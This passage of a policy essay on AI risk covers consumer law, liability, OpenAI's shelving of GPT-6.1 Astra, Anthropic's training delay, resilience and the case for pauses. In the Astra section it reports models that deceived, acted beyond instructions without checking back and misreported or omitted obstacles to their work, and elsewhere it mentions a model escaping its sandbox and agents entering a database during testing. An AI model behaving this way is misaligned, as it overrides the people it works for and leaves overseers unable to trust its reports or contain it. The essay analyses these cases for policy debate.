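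The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, so the FTC could in principle deal with the 10,000 separate losses that California's definition leaves out.

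The inquiry is good evidence that the two concerns can be separated in practice. A government agency is investigating what AI agents did, and could order companies to change their products, without taking any position on human extinction.

Consumer law is poorly suited to some of these incidents, though. The security company whose database Mythos 5 entered was not an Anthropic customer in that test, and neither were the Philadelphia police. The FTC may find it easier to show that a company exaggerated its safeguards to the people who pay for its models. Honest warnings are a defence against a charge of deception, so if a company told the public that its next model might kill everyone, the FTC would have to rely on its powers over unfairness instead.

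Lawsuits for damages have a related weakness. They encourage companies to take care only as long as somebody survives to sue and the company can afford to pay, and neither would be true after an extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks regulation is needed too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Amodei at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees, calling liability a vital tool that isn't enough on its own.

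### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the main reasons were that the model was too deceptive and that it was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than the previous one on two tests, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays the original Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

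These reasons would hold even if nobody had ever thought of existential risk. A company that asks an agent to update one spreadsheet doesn't want it to reorganise the whole folder and then misreport what it did. OpenAI would also have faced complaints, lost customers and perhaps been sued. A model that was worse than its predecessor in these respects was a poor product, however good it was at science or programming.

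The same results would also interest someone who feared a loss of control, since deceiving supervisors and exceeding instructions are two behaviors that would make a much more capable system hard to stop. Either concern led to the same decision, so OpenAI could act without settling how dangerous these behaviors would eventually be, and then keep working on the problem. By mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new model takes fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

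OpenAI acted on GPT-6.1 Astra although the model had hurt nobody, which is far below the company's own threshold for catastrophe. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous abilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. SB 53 also didn't require OpenAI to tell the public about the model. The law requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model, but OpenAI never deployed this one, and the law doesn't count deception as an incident if it occurs in a test designed to produce it.

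An earlier decision had more to do with large-scale danger. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Even that reason doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. A model that could break into well-defended systems by itself would be a serious problem for banks, hospitals and power companies, but they could recover from an attack.

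### Anthropic's delay of a training run

Two months after OpenAI shelved its model, Anthropic announced a delay at an earlier stage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the main passage. The delay is at least six weeks and is meant mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei writes that no safety or security incident prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, places the announcement in a campaign for slower AI development that Amodei began in September.

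The security reason holds even without existential risk. Someone can steal a model as soon as it exists, and one that is good at hacking would be valuable to criminals and rival governments. Anthropic would also lose a very expensive asset. The alignment reason partly holds without existential risk. Customers want agents that follow instructions, and the 2026 break-ins showed that a model can do harm during testing, before its release.

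Ordinary product safety does not explain as easily why Anthropic delayed the training itself, with no incident to respond to. Most companies would build the product, test it and decline to sell it if it failed, as OpenAI did. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that feared only faulty products could probably find a precaution that took less time, so the delay makes more sense if the next model might be dangerous even unsold.

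Amodei's essay supports this reading. He names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as dangers, and describes the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". But he argues that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely.

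His proposals for a federal law have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of development. Someone who cared only about recoverable harm could support the first three, which resemble rules for aircraft and medicines. But the speed limits make most sense to people who think AI could improve itself faster than anyone could supervise, a version of Good's intelligence explosion.

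Readers disagreed about how much the delay meant. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities work to safety work. Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. The response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

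### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object to making slower development the main defence against AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announce a new research organisation and set out the views behind it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They want a broad range of defences, with alignment as only one part, and they call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

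Kapoor and colleagues oppose relying on restraint partly for a practical reason. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so one company's decision to delay or retrain a model doesn't protect anyone from the models that others release. Nielsen made a similar point about safety limits that anyone can remove. Kapoor and colleagues also think that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its main mistake, which is to assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle in society. In their view, the two groups differ only over whether to hurry towards it or slow it down.

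The view builds on an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and cites Bostrom's work as an example of the opposite view, in which AI is like a separate species. If AI is more like electricity, people will find most of its dangers while using it and will have time to respond.

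Kapoor and colleagues want to measure recursive self-improvement rather than dismiss it. They see a growing gap between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended work. In an early test, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The result is useful evidence about those agents, but a poor basis for long-term confidence, because the models keep improving. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly for the same reason.

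Resilience helps against ordinary failures whatever caused them. The PyPI package did limited damage because an automated defence removed it quickly, and that defence would have worked as well against a human criminal. A power company that can run its grid by hand is safer from a reckless agent, a cyberattack and a software bug. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks.

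Preparing to recover from a catastrophe could also reduce existential risk. Under the formula in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, if the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 10 per cent, raising the chance of recovery from 90 to 95 per cent would halve the existential risk, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Better food reserves and hospitals could plausibly improve the chance of recovering from a pandemic by that much. They would help much less against a superintelligent system that kept trying to stop people from recovering.

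### When a pause is worth its cost

People who favour a pause can reply that resilience depends on surviving the first failure and learning from it, which an existential catastrophe rules out. They can add that only a risk this large justifies stopping a technology with such large benefits. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, yet hardly anyone wants to ban cars. If the worst AI could do were cause an accident costing a billion dollars, a worldwide ban on advanced systems would look absurd.

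This argument is persuasive about a long, general ban but much less so about pauses in general. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes that killed 346 people, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. Regulators didn't need to believe that the aircraft threatened humanity. The grounding applied to one model, airlines had other aircraft to fly, and engineers knew roughly what to fix. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was similar, and regulators could require such decisions on the same grounds. Even a general pause might be justified without existential stakes in the strict sense. A substantial chance of a pandemic that killed a billion people would be a strong reason to stop, even if humanity was sure to recover.

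Lifland would go much further than a product recall and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because he doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Someone who expected only more break-ins and false reports would find these measures far out of proportion.

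High stakes aren't enough to justify a company stopping alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which a fast but careful company has an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome, while its rivals would have 60 per cent if they got there first. If the careful company stops and the others don't, the chance of a good outcome falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, and companies are likely to overrate their own carefulness. Lifland's plan allows for the same problem between countries. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.
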